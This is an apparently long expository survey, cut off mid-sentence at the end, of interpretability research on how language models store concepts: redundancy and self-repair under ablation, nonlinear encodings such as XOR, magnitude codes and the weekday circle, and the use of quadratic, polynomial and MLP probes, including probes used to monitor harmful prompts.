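The word "distributed" is often used without distinguishing neurons from directions. *Representational Capacity* (2026) calls a representation distributed when each concept is spread over many coordinates and each coordinate contributes to many concepts. Such a concept may still lie along a single direction. For example, if it lies along (½, ½, ½, ½), deleting any one coordinate leaves three quarters of its squared length, while projecting out the direction removes it entirely.

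The number of coordinates a concept uses depends on the choice of axes. Rotating the residual stream can turn (½, ½, ½, ½) into (1, 0, 0, 0) without changing the model's behaviour, but it can't turn one direction into two. Inside a feed-forward layer, the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, so the axes matter and it makes sense to ask how many neurons respond to a concept.

A model stores a concept redundantly in the full sense only if its later layers can still use the concept after someone removes one carrier. A second readable copy doesn't guarantee this. In the example h = (y, y), later layers might read only the first coordinate. Removing that coordinate would then ruin the model's answers, although a newly trained probe could still read y from the second.

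Jiang tested networks on tasks that require tracking something, such as whether a string has an odd or even number of ones (its parity), the result of a series of permutations, or the depth of nested brackets. After Jiang removed one direction from a layer, a newly trained probe came within 0.02 of the original accuracy in 58 of 60 runs. The networks lost at most 4.9% of their above-chance accuracy on parity and permutations. Jiang then removed all the directions that INLP had found, up to 100 in a 128-dimensional layer. The networks now lost between 78 and 98% of their above-chance accuracy in nine of ten combinations of task and architecture, while removing random sets of the same size reduced it by at most 3.9%. The small loss from removing one direction would, on its own, have suggested that the networks didn't use what the probe read.

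The random control is essential because, on the bracket task, INLP always reached the limit of 100 directions, and removing 100 random ones was enough to lower the networks' performance by 31 to 64%. In two larger pretrained models that Jiang fine-tuned on parity, removing 256 INLP directions lowered performance by 71 and 89%, compared with less than 3% for random directions. But across the pretrained experiments, INLP brought the probe to chance in only 4 of 16 cases. Jiang takes this as a sign that wider layers hold the concept more redundantly. The two-coordinate example is a reason for caution, because a fresh probe can recover there even without a second carrier of the concept.

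In one run, by contrast, removing 23 directions from the last layer of a small network with the Mamba architecture, an alternative to the transformer, reduced the probe's accuracy to chance, but the network still solved the parity task. Only a rescaling step and the readout follow that layer, so its activations must still have contained the parity in a form the probes did not detect.

### Does another part take over?

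Redundancy is easier to recognise when one part of a network visibly takes over after another fails. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) reported something like this in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model. They gave the model factual prompts, such as ones about the sport a named athlete plays, and replaced one attention layer's output with its output on a different prompt. They then measured how much each later layer added to the score of the token that the intact model preferred.

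In their examples, the attention in a later layer contributed more after the replacement. Late feed-forward layers, which normally lower the preferred token's score, lowered it less. At middle layers, these two changes together restored about 70% of the lost score. Earlier researchers had seen similar "backup heads" in GPT-2 and suspected that dropout, a training method that switches off random parts of a network, had made the model robust to damage. But the Chinchilla model was trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the general explanation.

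Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, tested individual attention heads on ordinary text from the models' training data. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the score of the correct token, but replacing its output lowers the score by only 0.2, they count the 0.3 difference as self-repair. They found self-repair in several model families. It was incomplete on average, and it varied so much from token to token that replacing a head's output sometimes improved the prediction.

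They attributed perhaps 30% of the effect to the rescaling step before the readout. Removing a head usually shortens the activation, so dividing by the activation's length amplifies what remains. Suppose the correct token's score is 15, and removing the head directly lowers it by about 0.5. If rescaling amplifies the rest by 2%, it adds back 0.3 and reduces the loss to about 0.2, even though no other part of the model has taken over the head's function.

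Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, propose that much of the remaining effect isn't a takeover either. They studied true/false judgements in four language models and found one or two neurons in each that carried slightly more than half of the effect on the answer. Instead of only deleting these neurons' signal, they reduced it in steps to zero and then reversed it. They measured how much each of 81 later components, mostly single neurons, contributed to the answer at each step. Their model for a component's contribution is

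E(λ) = own + γλ

where λ is 1 for the normal signal, 0 for no signal and −1 for a reversed one. A backup that switches on after damage would stay at its usual level until the signal was nearly gone. The measured contributions instead followed a straight line, and lines fitted at three values of λ predicted the contributions at others fairly well. The slope γ was reliably different from zero for 68 of the 81 components and negative for 52 of them. Ahmad and colleagues call the 52 counterweights, because they oppose the main neurons all the time.

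A counterweight can look like a backup. Suppose a neuron adds 10 to a score and a counterweight always subtracts 30% of the neuron's contribution, which leaves 7. Deleting the neuron also ends the subtraction, so the score falls by 7 instead of 10. The network appears to have repaired 3 points of damage, although it contains no second copy of anything. Counterweights may be less common in other components, because Ahmad and colleagues chose the 81 components for their links to words for true and false. The straight line also holds only between the normal and the fully reversed signal.

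Components often oppose each other in undamaged models, which supports this explanation. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what successive layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven model families, the contributions of neighbouring layers pointed in partly opposite directions, with an average cosine of about −0.2. If two such contributions have the same length, the later one cancels about a fifth of the earlier one. When they changed the strength of the earlier contribution, the strength of the correction changed with it.

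*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) describes an experiment that removed ten retrieval heads from Pythia-410M, one at a time. As these heads were removed, other heads that had been suppressing the same output almost stopped doing so, and the overall backup response grew. But when the experimenters cut only the direct path from the retrieval heads into selected backup heads, those backup heads did not respond. Losing that direct input therefore cannot by itself explain why they contribute more after a full removal.

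### Rewriting a concept after its removal

Later layers can also rebuild a concept after its removal, using whatever else the activation contains. This is closer to true redundancy, since the model can go on using the concept. The clearest example comes from *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026), which studies transformers that pass an activation through the same layers several times. In one of them, Ouro, removing a concept's direction during the second loop left all 42 answers unchanged, because later loops derived the concept again. Removing ten directions in the same loop left only 6 of the 42 unchanged. But removing more directions can also do more general damage, so the drop does not prove that the ten directions held ten copies of the concept.

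Experimenters who want to remove a concept from an ordinary transformer often intervene at every layer, because later layers can restore a component that was removed at only one. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) describes projecting one direction out at all 80 layers of a model. Derailed responses fell from 21 to 9 in 50 on one half of the data, and from 23 to 5 on the other. The direction therefore accounted for most of the derailment, and the remaining cases could have come from a second carrier or a different cause.

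*LEACE* fits and applies its map one layer at a time, so each new map is fitted to activations that the earlier maps have already changed. Removing linearly encoded parts of speech in this way raised the prediction loss of LLaMA 7B from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while removing random subspaces of the same size left it at 0.69. Anything the later layers could rebuild did not make up for the loss of this information.

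A convincing test of whether two directions redundantly carry a concept would remove each alone, then both together, and compare the damage with that from removing random directions. If the two are redundant, the model's behaviour should survive either single removal but fail when both are removed. We don't know how often trained models would pass this test, and the answer may depend on the model family. *The Concept Allocation Zone* (2026) found that in Pythia, GPT-2 and OPT a concept's direction persists through the later layers, so suppressing it worked about equally well at any of them. The choice of layer mattered more in Qwen and Gemma. The paper describes the older models' encoding as redundant and the newer models' as sparse, but the two groups also represent token positions differently, and the comparison cannot show which difference explains the result.

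## What does a concept look like when no linear probe can read it?

Logistic regression learns nothing about a concept when the positive and negative examples have the same average activation. The two classes can still lie in different places around that average, and a nonlinear function can then separate them.

### The product of two signs

Suppose a speaker affirms or denies a claim, which is either true or false. The speaker is wrong after affirming a false claim or denying a true one. A layer stores the speaker's answer in its first coordinate and the truth of the claim in its second:

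| Speaker | Claim | Activation (h₁, h₂) | Speaker is | h₁h₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| affirms | true | (2, 1) | right | 2 |
| denies | false | (−2, −1) | right | 2 |
| affirms | false | (2, −1) | wrong | −2 |
| denies | true | (−2, 1) | wrong | −2 |

If the four cases are equally common, right and wrong answers both have a mean activation of (0, 0), but the product h₁h₂ separates them perfectly. Logicians call this pattern exclusive or (XOR), because the speaker is wrong when either the speaker denies the claim or the claim is false, but not both.

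As in the earlier example of deception and plural, every linear probe has an AUROC of 0.5 here. Each class contains the mirror image of each of its activations, so flipping the sign of a probe's weights leaves each class with the same set of scores, and the AUROC stays the same. But flipping the sign also reverses the ranking, which changes an AUROC of A into 1 − A, so A must be 0.5. Accuracy can be higher than 0.5, because a straight line can separate one corner of the pattern from the other three. A probe that classifies only (2, 1) as right is correct in three of the four cases, though logistic regression doesn't find it.

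It is debatable whether this layer encodes error. The layer stores two other concepts linearly, and the probe multiplies them. The same kind of probe can read the exclusive or of any two unrelated yes/no concepts that a layer stores along separate directions. A layer with 100 such concepts has 4,950 pairs, and the model may never compute the exclusive or of most of them.

### Black and white, or mine and theirs

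A well-known example of a nonlinear encoding turned out to depend on the researchers' choice of labels. In 2022, Kenneth Li and colleagues studied Othello-GPT, a transformer trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from the moves so far. They tried to read from its activations whether each square was empty, black or white. Linear probes failed but nonlinear probes succeeded, and changing the board state that the nonlinear probes had found also changed the model's behaviour.

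Neel Nanda later replaced the labels "black" and "white" with "mine" and "theirs", where "mine" means the pieces of the player whose turn it is. With these labels, linear probes could read the board.

The two sets of labels differ by the product in the table above. For an occupied square, let m be 1 if the disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let t be 1 when black is about to move and −1 when white is. The disc is black when mt = 1 and white when mt = −1. If the model stores m along some direction, a black disc is at 1 on black's turns and at −1 on white's turns, and a white disc is the reverse. Both average 0 over equal numbers of black's and white's turns. The nonlinear probes had to combine m with information about whose turn it was.

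Training separate linear probes on black's turns and white's turns could have revealed this. Both should succeed, but with roughly opposite weights. When a concept looks nonlinear, it is worth testing whether it becomes linear once some other variable is held fixed, because the researcher's labels may not match the variables the model represents.

### Distance from zero

A network can also store two concepts along one direction, using the sign of the projection for one and its size for the other. Suppose the sign shows whether a text mentions food, and a small projection means that it mentions a country:

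| Mentions food | Mentions a country | Projection h | h² |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | no | 2 | 4 |
| yes | yes | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| no | yes | −0.5 | 0.25 |
| no | no | −2 | 4 |

With equal numbers of each kind of text, the mean projection is 0 whether or not a text mentions a country. By the same mirror-image argument, every linear probe for "country" has an AUROC of 0.5. If the projection is squared, any threshold between 0.25 and 4 classifies all four texts correctly.

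The equal means depend on the dataset as well as on the encoding. If 80% of the texts without a country mentioned food, but only half of those with one did, the mean would be 1.2 for texts without a country and 0 for texts with one. A linear probe that gave higher scores to lower projections would then reach an AUROC of 0.8, even though the network stored both concepts exactly as before. If every text mentioned food, a linear probe could read "country" perfectly.

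A difference in size can also be much less clear than in this table. If the projections of both classes follow bell curves centred on 0, with one three times as wide as the other, the squared projection has an AUROC of only about 0.80.

### A classifier that stores country on the food axis

BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety, set a competition called *Technical AI Safety Puzzle #1* about a network that behaves much like this example. A small language model turns a short text into 384 numbers. A feed-forward network then uses them to predict eight yes/no features of the text, such as whether it contains a person's name or is a question, each with roughly 95% accuracy or better. Entrants had to find the one feature that the feed-forward network does not represent linearly at a layer of 64 neurons.

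One entrant trained a logistic regression and a small MLP for each feature. For seven features, both probes had an AUROC of at least 0.995 and differed by no more than 0.001. For "country", the linear probe scored 0.487 and the MLP 0.987. The entrant then tested possible explanations, from the simplest to the more complex:

- **A combination of other labels.** "Country" might simply have been the exclusive or, "and" or "or" of two other features. In 63 such comparisons, the best match agreed with the country label on 51.2% of texts, so it was a separate feature.
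- **One cluster for each class.** Assigning each text to the class with the nearer mean activation was right 49.5% of the time, as one would expect if the means nearly coincide.
- **The length of the activation.** Texts that mentioned a country had shorter activations on average, which gave an AUROC of 0.79. Size clearly mattered, but not equally in every direction.
- **A quadratic function.** Logistic regression on the squares and products of eight coordinates, chosen as the directions of greatest variation, reached 0.973.

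The quadratic function also revealed the form of the encoding. Apart from its linear part, it is a sum of squared projections onto directions at right angles:

score = λ₁(q₁·h)² + λ₂(q₂·h)² + …

The size of each λ shows how much its direction matters. A product of two signs needs two terms of opposite sign, because h₁h₂ = ½u² − ½v², where u and v are the projections onto the two diagonals. Here a single term dominated, with a λ of −8.47, more than three times the size of any other. Because this λ was negative, the score fell as an activation moved away from zero along q₁ in either direction. That squared projection alone had an AUROC of 0.944.

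The direction q₁ had a cosine of 0.87 with the weights of the linear probe for "food". When the entrant squared the projection onto the food direction itself, the AUROC for "country" rose to 0.976. This did not come from a correlation between the two labels, which were nearly independent, with 365 to 386 texts in each of the four combinations.

Two bell curves centred on zero would give an AUROC of 0.976 only if one were more than 26 times as wide as the other, so the texts without a country must lie mostly in groups away from zero. Another entrant's plots show such groups in a plane, where the direction from the centre depends on food and sentiment and the distance depends on "country". This entrant also tested whether the network used the distance. Moving texts with a country outwards changed the network's "country" prediction in 99.2% of cases, and moving texts without one inwards changed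 it in 82.1%. The predictions for the other seven features changed in about 1% of cases.

BlueDot says that it trained the model, but not whether the unusual encoding arose by itself or the designers built it in. Some indirect evidence suggests design. Just before the layer's activation function, a linear probe can still read "country" well, mostly from 53 neurons with negative values. The function sets negative values to zero, which erases this linear copy and leaves only the distance. It would be quite a coincidence if this happened without design at the very layer the puzzle is about. The classifier shows that a network can compute accurately with such an encoding, but it is not evidence that ordinary training tends to produce one.

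### Magnitude codes in recurrent networks

*Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (Csordás, Potts and colleagues, 2024) gives better evidence on that point. Csordás and colleagues trained networks with gated recurrent units (GRUs) to memorise a sequence and then repeat it. This kind of network reads the sequence one token at a time and stores information about it in a single vector. The smallest networks, with vectors of 48 or 64 numbers, distinguished the tokens at different positions by magnitude instead of giving each position its own direction. Csordás and colleagues compare this encoding to the layers of an onion.

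A simplified version with two tokens, a and b, each equal to 1 or −1, shows how this can work. Let the network store

h = 4a + b

so that h is 5, 3, −3 or −5. The sign of h gives a, and subtracting 4a then leaves b. A linear probe for b sees the positive examples at 5 and −3 and the negative ones at 3 and −5. It ranks three of the four pairs correctly, for an AUROC of 0.75. The class means are 1 and −1, so here the concept isn't completely hidden from a linear probe. It is just much harder to read than it would be after the subtraction.

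Csordás and colleagues found only magnitude codes in the two smallest network sizes. Networks with 128, 512 or 1,024 dimensions learned a separate linear subspace for each position, although they were also compatible with an onion-like mechanism. This fits the idea that a network stores information nonlinearly when it has too few directions. Language models have thousands of dimensions but also far more to store, so we can't tell from this experiment whether they have too few directions as well.

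### Days on a circle

In a language model, the best-known departure from one direction per concept is a circle. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found the days of the week arranged in order around a circle in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, along with the months of the year. If Monday is at an angle of 0, the days have these coordinates:

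| Day | First coordinate (cosine) | Second coordinate (sine) |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Tuesday | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| Wednesday | −0.22 | 0.97 |
| Thursday | −0.90 | 0.43 |
| Friday | −0.90 | −0.43 |
| Saturday | −0.22 | −0.97 |
| Sunday | 0.62 | −0.78 |

Linear probes can read this encoding. Each of a day's two coordinates is a weighted sum of the activation's coordinates, so two linear probes can find the day's position, and trigonometry converts that position into an angle. A single linear probe can also answer many yes/no questions. It can detect Monday by checking whether the first coordinate is above 0.8. To detect the weekend, it can weight the two coordinates by (0.22, −0.97), which gives Saturday and Sunday a score of 0.90 and every other day at most 0.22. The same method works for any run of neighbouring days.

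A linear probe has trouble with concepts that alternate around the circle, such as whether a month is odd- or even-numbered. The six even months form a regular hexagon, and the six odd months form another with the same centre. The class means therefore coincide, so a linear probe restricted to this plane cannot separate the two classes. A quadratic probe fails too, because any polynomial in the two coordinates of degree 5 or lower has the same average over both hexagons. The simplest polynomial that separates them is cos 6θ, where θ is the month's angle, and it has degree 6. But a real activation has many other dimensions, and the twelve month names probably differ in those as well. If they do, a linear probe on the whole activation can still separate odd months from even ones.

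Engels and colleagues make the same distinction, calling the circles linear because they lie in a plane and nonlinear only because one direction is not enough to represent them. They count a feature as genuinely multidimensional if no choice of axes splits it into two statistically independent parts, or into parts that are never active together. The latitude and longitude of places could be two independent features, but the coordinates of a circle depend on each other, since a cosine of −0.22 leaves only two possible values for the sine.

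To find such features, they used sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to rebuild each activation from a few of many learned directions. They grouped similar directions and looked at the part of the activations that each group rebuilt. Among 1,000 groups from GPT-2, the circles for days, months and years of the twentieth century ranked 9th, 28th and 15th on a combined measure of the two criteria. They found few other groups they could interpret, and it is unclear whether such features are rare or the method misses them.

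Engels and colleagues then tested whether models use the circles, with questions such as which day comes two days after Monday. Mistral 7B got 31 of 49 weekday questions right and Llama 3 8B got 29. GPT-2 got only 8, although it also has the circle. In Mistral and Llama, they moved the point for the starting day to another day's place on the circle and set the rest of the activation to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation, so the circle is enough to carry the starting day. But because the experiment removed any other copy of the day, it doesn't show how much the intact model relies on the circle. In 2026, Sheridan Feucht and colleagues concluded that Llama reasons about cyclic concepts with ordinary base-10 addition, so a model can have a circle without computing the answer on it.

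### Seven points or a ring

If the model used the whole circle, the points between Monday and Tuesday should also mean something. Engels and colleagues found a hint of this in Mistral, where "very early on Monday" lay slightly towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" slightly towards Tuesday. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) tested the idea more thoroughly, mainly on Llama 3.1 8B.

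Clock times moved the weekday activations by at most 6.3 degrees around the circle, where neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved them about as far. When Gupta and colleagues pushed an activation halfway towards the next day, the model's predicted departure time for a train changed by less than 0.02 hours. A push of the same size along a direction outside the circle's plane, taken from the difference between late and early times, changed it by more than an hour. The model had a direction for time of day, but it was almost at right angles to the circle's plane.

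Pushing activations steadily around the circle in an early layer also changed the model's output unevenly, slowly near each weekday and quickly in between, which suggests seven separate states. Earlier work had found a smooth response, but Gupta and colleagues could reproduce it only by intervening close to the output. They caution that their result may not apply to a continuous concept like colour, because weekdays are already discrete.

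Other work from 2025 and 2026 describes further shapes, including helices for numbers. A helix turns around an axis as it moves along it. A linear probe can read a number's approximate size from its position along the axis, but needs two more coordinates to find its place within a turn. *Localizing and Evaluating Multinomial Concepts with Affine Subspaces* (ICML 2026) models concepts with many values more simply, each as a flat subspace of several dimensions that need not pass through the origin. Such a plane can contain the whole circle of weekdays, but it also contains points that match no weekday, such as the centre. The method therefore measures how precisely a subspace fits a concept and how much of the concept it covers.

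The centre of the weekday circle may represent uncertainty about the day. Gupta and colleagues gave Llama sentences that varied in how definite they were about a day, such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves." As the two days became equally likely, the activations moved inwards, close to the line from one of the days to the centre, rather than around the circle from one day to the other. For days two apart, their average distance from the centre fell from 0.56 to 0.43 of the circle's radius.

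Distance within this plane thus encodes uncertainty, as it encoded "country" in BlueDot's classifier. If a dataset covered all seven days evenly, definite and indefinite sentences would both average out near the centre, and a linear probe limited to the plane would miss the difference. A linear probe on the full activation might still detect it. In GPT-2, Engels and colleagues found that the circle's radius grew with the projection onto a third direction, so the arrangement resembled a cone. If Llama's weekdays have the same shape, a linear probe could read uncertainty from an activation's height along the cone.

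## Can a nonlinear probe recover what a linear probe missed?

In BlueDot's classifier, replacing a linear probe with a small MLP raised the AUROC for "country" from 0.487 to 0.987. Gains on ordinary language models have mostly been much smaller. These gains depend on which boundaries the probe can draw, how many examples are available to fit it, and whether the linear probe had missed anything. A success is harder to interpret with a flexible probe, because the probe may compute the concept from other information in the activation.

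### Probe families and their sizes

The most direct extension of a linear probe is a full quadratic, which adds a weight for the square of each coordinate and for the product of each pair:

score = b + Σ wᵢhᵢ + Σ mᵢⱼhᵢhⱼ (with i ≤ j)

A full quadratic probe on d coordinates has d(d + 1)/2 second-order weights, or about 8.4 million for d = 4,096. Lee and Kondor trained such probes to tell singular words from plural ones in the Pythia language models. With 512 coordinates, a linear probe took 38 seconds to train and a full quadratic probe took 44 minutes. With 768 coordinates, the quadratic probe exceeded their computing budget.

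A low-rank quadratic saves most of these weights by using only a few products of weighted sums. With a single product, it is

score = b + w·h + α(u·h + c)(v·h + e)

A single product of two projections, onto directions u and v, is enough for both of the simplest nonlinear patterns. If the projection onto u indicates whether a speaker affirms a claim and the projection onto v indicates whether the claim is true, their product indicates whether the speaker is right. If u and v are the same direction, the product is a squared projection, which is what detecting "country" required.

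Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, use higher degrees in what they call a truncated polynomial classifier. For each degree k from 2 to 5, it adds 64 terms of the form λ(u·h)ᵏ, each with its own λ and u. They first fit the linear probe, then freeze its weights and fit the quadratic terms to improve on it, then freeze those and fit the cubic terms, and so on. A monitor can therefore stop after any degree, or compute the higher terms only for uncertain cases, such as when the probability so far is between 0.2 and 0.8. On Gemma 3 27B, this selective version often performed as well as the whole polynomial while using only slightly more weights per prompt than the linear probe.

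An MLP probe passes several weighted sums through a simple nonlinear function and adds up the results:

score = c + a₁·max(0, u₁·h + b₁) + … + aₘ·max(0, uₘ·h + bₘ)

With enough neurons, it can approximate any continuous boundary within a bounded region.

| Probe | Weights for 4,096 coordinates |
|---|---|
| Linear | 4,097 |
| Quadratic with one product | 12,292 |
| MLP with 64 neurons | 262,273 |
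| Truncated polynomial, degree 5, 64 terms per degree | 1,052,929 |
| Full quadratic | 8,394,753 |
| Full cubic | about 11.5 billion |

The number of weights in a probe is a poor guide to what it can separate. In the plane of the month circle, a full quadratic probe cannot tell odd months from even ones despite its many weights, but an MLP with only 11 neurons can. Projecting the twelve points onto a suitable line gives twelve different numbers, and a zigzag function with one bend per neuron can take any chosen values at those points. Lee and Kondor tested polynomials on 2N points around a circle with alternating labels. For every N from 2 to 8, polynomials of degree N − 1 did no better than chance, while those of degree N classified 98.5 to 99.5% of new points correctly.

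### Why polynomials?

If a model's coordinates are arbitrary, a family of probes should be able to express the same readings whichever coordinates the model uses. Otherwise a concept could appear readable in one copy of a model and unreadable in a recoded copy that behaves identically.

A probe that uses only the squares of individual coordinates has this defect. In the earlier example of a speaker who is right or wrong, the activations were (2, 1), (−2, −1), (2, −1) and (−2, 1). The squares are 4 and 1 in all four cases, so the probe cannot distinguish a right speaker from a wrong one. After a rotation by 45 degrees, the squares are 4.5 and 0.5 when the speaker is right and 0.5 and 4.5 when the speaker is wrong. The same kind of probe can now classify every case correctly, although the information in the activations has not changed.

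Lee and Kondor looked for families without this defect. They considered spaces of continuous probes in which every probe is a weighted sum of functions from one finite list. For linear probes, the list contains the coordinates and the constant 1. They also required that recoding the activations h as Ah + t, for any invertible matrix A and any shift t, turn every probe in the space into a probe that is also in the space. They proved that, apart from the space containing only zero, the spaces that meet both conditions are exactly the polynomials up to some fixed degree. Degree 1 gives linear probes, and degree 2 gives full quadratics.

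The case of a single coordinate x shows why. If every shift of x turns the functions in a finite list into weighted sums of functions in that list, then by a classical result they can only be polynomials, exponentials, sine waves, or sums and products of these. Requiring the same for stretches of x rules out the exponentials and sine waves. Stretching turns eˣ into e²ˣ, e³ˣ and so on, for example, and no finite list can generate all of these. That leaves polynomials, and a list with x² also needs the lower powers, since shifting x² by 1 gives x² + 2x + 1. With more coordinates, the list also needs products of coordinates, because rotating by 45 degrees turns h₁² into ½(h₁ + h₂)², which contains h₁h₂.

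MLP probes still don't depend on the choice of coordinates. An MLP's first layer can absorb any invertible recoding, so MLPs with 64 neurons can compute the same set of scores before and after it. The theorem doesn't cover these MLPs because the sum of two of them may need 128 neurons, so they don't form a linear space. Low-rank quadratics don't form a linear space either, since adding two of them can double the number of products, but Lee and Kondor recommend them because recoding preserves their rank.

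The theorem also assumes that every invertible recoding is possible, which Lee and Kondor establish only for the final hidden state. If a transformer permits only rotations of its residual stream, those rotations don't affect a probe that measures the length of an activation, although length is not a polynomial. Lee and Kondor acknowledge that middle layers could therefore allow richer families of probes.

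Training can make a probe's results depend on the encoding, even when the probe can represent the same functions in every encoding. Lee and Kondor took activations from Pythia-70M, reduced them to 29 coordinates, recoded them in 20 random ways and retrained each probe every time. Across recodings, the standard deviation of AUROC was 0.0011 for a quadratic with one product, 0.0040 for a full quadratic and 0.19 for an MLP with about as many weights as the other probes. The MLP's average AUROC was 0.848, compared with 0.985 for both quadratics and 0.969 for the linear probe. The MLP could have represented the same functions in every version, so its failures must have come from training, and an MLP that finds nothing in another experiment may also have trained badly.

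### Gains on products of concepts

In language models, Lee and Kondor obtained their largest gains on subject–verb agreement. They paired subjects and verbs from different English sentences and tested whether a classifier could detect whether the two words matched in number. Thirty linear probes scored each word for grammatical features such as number, tense and part of speech. A second classifier then combined the 60 scores for the pair.

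| Model | Linear combination | Full quadratic | Quadratic with one product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.733 | 0.819 | 0.901 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.740 | 0.855 | 0.930 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.755 | 0.872 | 0.955 |

The single product raised the AUROC by 0.168 to 0.200. The full quadratic can compute every function that the smaller one can, but it did worse on new pairs because it overfitted. Its AUROC on the training pairs was at least 0.995.

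A linear combination probably scores above 0.5 because singular words are more common than plural ones. Without that imbalance, it might be expected to score 0.5, since matching in number is the product of two signs. If three-quarters of the matching pairs were singular, a score that added up the evidence for "singular" would rank those pairs above all the mismatched pairs and the plural pairs below all the mismatched pairs, for an AUROC of 0.75.

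However, the models never processed the two words together, so neither word's activation could contain the answer. The second classifier computed the agreement from two concepts that linear probes could already read. A simple rule that thresholded the linear probes' scores reached a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on the two classes) of 80.5% on Pythia-410M, compared with 86.3% for a quadratic classifier on nine number-related scores. The experiment shows that a product is useful when the concept is a product, but it doesn't show that the model had stored a concept nonlinearly.

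It also shows that a product is much easier to find once the relevant directions are known. The linear and product-based probes that Lee and Kondor trained directly on the two words' full activations had AUROCs 20 to 32 points below that of the single product of scores.

The same approach can help with monitoring. A model makes a mistake if it complies with a harmful request or refuses a harmless one, so a mistake is the exclusive or (XOR) of risk and refusal. Lee and Kondor combined a score for risk in the prompt with a score for refusal in the response. The product of the two scores detected mistakes with an AUROC of 0.976, compared with 0.906 for a linear combination.

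### Gains on harmful prompts

Oldfield and colleagues tested nonlinear probes on a task that was not designed to require them. The dataset, WildGuardMix, has about 87,000 training prompts and 1,700 test prompts labelled as harmful or harmless, many of them written to mislead safety systems. The researchers averaged each prompt's activations over its tokens, trained the probes on 80% of the training prompts, and kept the rest for validation. The F1 scores below, out of 100, combine the share of harmful prompts that a probe flags with the share of flagged prompts that are harmful.

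| Model | Linear, test | MLP, test | Polynomial, test | Polynomial's gain over linear, validation | Polynomial's gain over linear, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 88.03 | 88.49 | 88.86 | 0.51 | 0.83 |
| Qwen3 30B | 85.53 | 85.48 | 85.57 | 1.85 | 0.04 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 86.70 | 87.86 | 88.05 | 0.76 | 1.35 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 83.24 | 83.77 | 84.48 | 2.08 | 1.24 |

The polynomial probe scored higher than the linear probe on all four models, but by at most 1.35 points on the test prompts. On Qwen, its gain was nearly two points on the validation prompts but close to zero on the test prompts. All three kinds of probe scored 9 to 14 points lower on the test prompts than on the validation prompts, so the change of data affected the scores far more than the choice of probe did.

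Oldfield and colleagues report that, on some models, the polynomial probe was up to 10% more accurate than a linear probe for particular categories of harmful prompt. A developer who cares most about one of those categories could therefore benefit more than the overall score suggests.

They also argue that a polynomial is easier to interpret than an MLP, because its quadratic part assigns an exact contribution to every pair of coordinates. The polynomial gave a prompt asking how to build a nuclear bomb a score of 18.11, and the pairs they highlight as contributing most towards "harmful" each added about 0.005. The explanation is exact but spread over a huge number of pairs. It also depends on the axes, since rotating the residual stream would divide the same score among different pairs.

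### Concepts that gain little

The linear probe distinguished singular from plural as well as the quadratic probe did. On Pythia-70M, Lee and Kondor measured a balanced accuracy of 91.9% for the linear probe and 91.7% for the full quadratic. Quadratic terms helped slightly with combinations that use "and", such as whether a word is a singular noun and also the subject of its sentence. Across three such combinations and three model sizes, adding quadratic terms to a classifier on the probe scores raised the AUROC by 0.2 to 2.0 points, and cubic terms added at most another 0.1. A straight boundary can separate the positive examples of an "and" from the rest because they all lie in one corner of the space of probe scores.

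A nonlinear probe must be compared with a trained linear probe. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) instead used the logit lens, which applies the model's own readout to a hidden layer and checks whether the right answer ranks first. For prompts such as "Paris is the capital of", it was right at most 28% of the time in Gemma 2 2B. After an MLP corrected the activations, the same readout was right 100% of the time. Billa treats the difference as a measure of nonlinear encoding.

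But the logit lens is a fixed linear map, and the concept might lie in directions that the final readout doesn't use. Billa's results suggest this explains much of the gap. At layer 22, a version of the logit lens with a trained linear correction was right 69.8% of the time, versus 26.0% without it. A trained logistic regression exceeded 93% accuracy at every layer, though its task may have been easier than choosing one token from about 256,000.

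### When the probe learns the task

If a nonlinear probe recovers the exclusive-or (XOR) of two concepts, the probe may have computed it from concepts that the model stored separately. In general, the more a probe can compute, the weaker its success is as evidence about what the model has computed. In the extreme case, someone could use the rest of a language model as a probe on the input tokens' vectors and "find" almost any concept in them.

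Probes can also memorise words. If "walked" appears many times in the training data, a probe can learn to label that word "past tense" without finding a direction shared by all past-tense verbs. It will then do well on test sentences that contain the same words.

John Hewitt and Percy Liang introduced control tasks in 2019 to measure this ability. A control task gives every distinct word a random label, which the word keeps wherever it appears. For example, "walked" might always be in class 3 and "jumped" always in class 1. The labels have no meaning, so a probe can predict them on new sentences only by memorising each word's label. If each example got its own random label instead, no probe could predict the labels on new examples. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the control labels.

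In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Li and Subramani (2025) used this method on 25 language models and six languages. At each layer, they trained a linear probe and an MLP with 64 neurons to predict a word's inflection, such as plural or past tense, and its base form, such as "walk" for "walked". In the last layer of Llama 3 8B, the linear probe identified the inflection of English words with 96.2% accuracy but was right only 46.5% of the time on the random labels, a selectivity of 49.7 points. For base forms in the first layer, its accuracy was 86.4% but its selectivity was −0.3 points, which means it could learn random labels for words just as well as their real base forms.

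For base forms, a selectivity near zero is hard to avoid. Nearly every word has one base form, so the real task, like the control task, consists largely of learning a label for each word. A probe can succeed on the control task only if it recognises words, so the low score doesn't mean that the activation lacks the word's identity.

The MLP was often slightly more accurate than the linear probe, but it was usually no more selective. Li and Subramani subtract the linear probe's selectivity from the MLP's, and for most models and layers the difference was near zero or negative. An invented example shows how accuracy can rise while selectivity falls:

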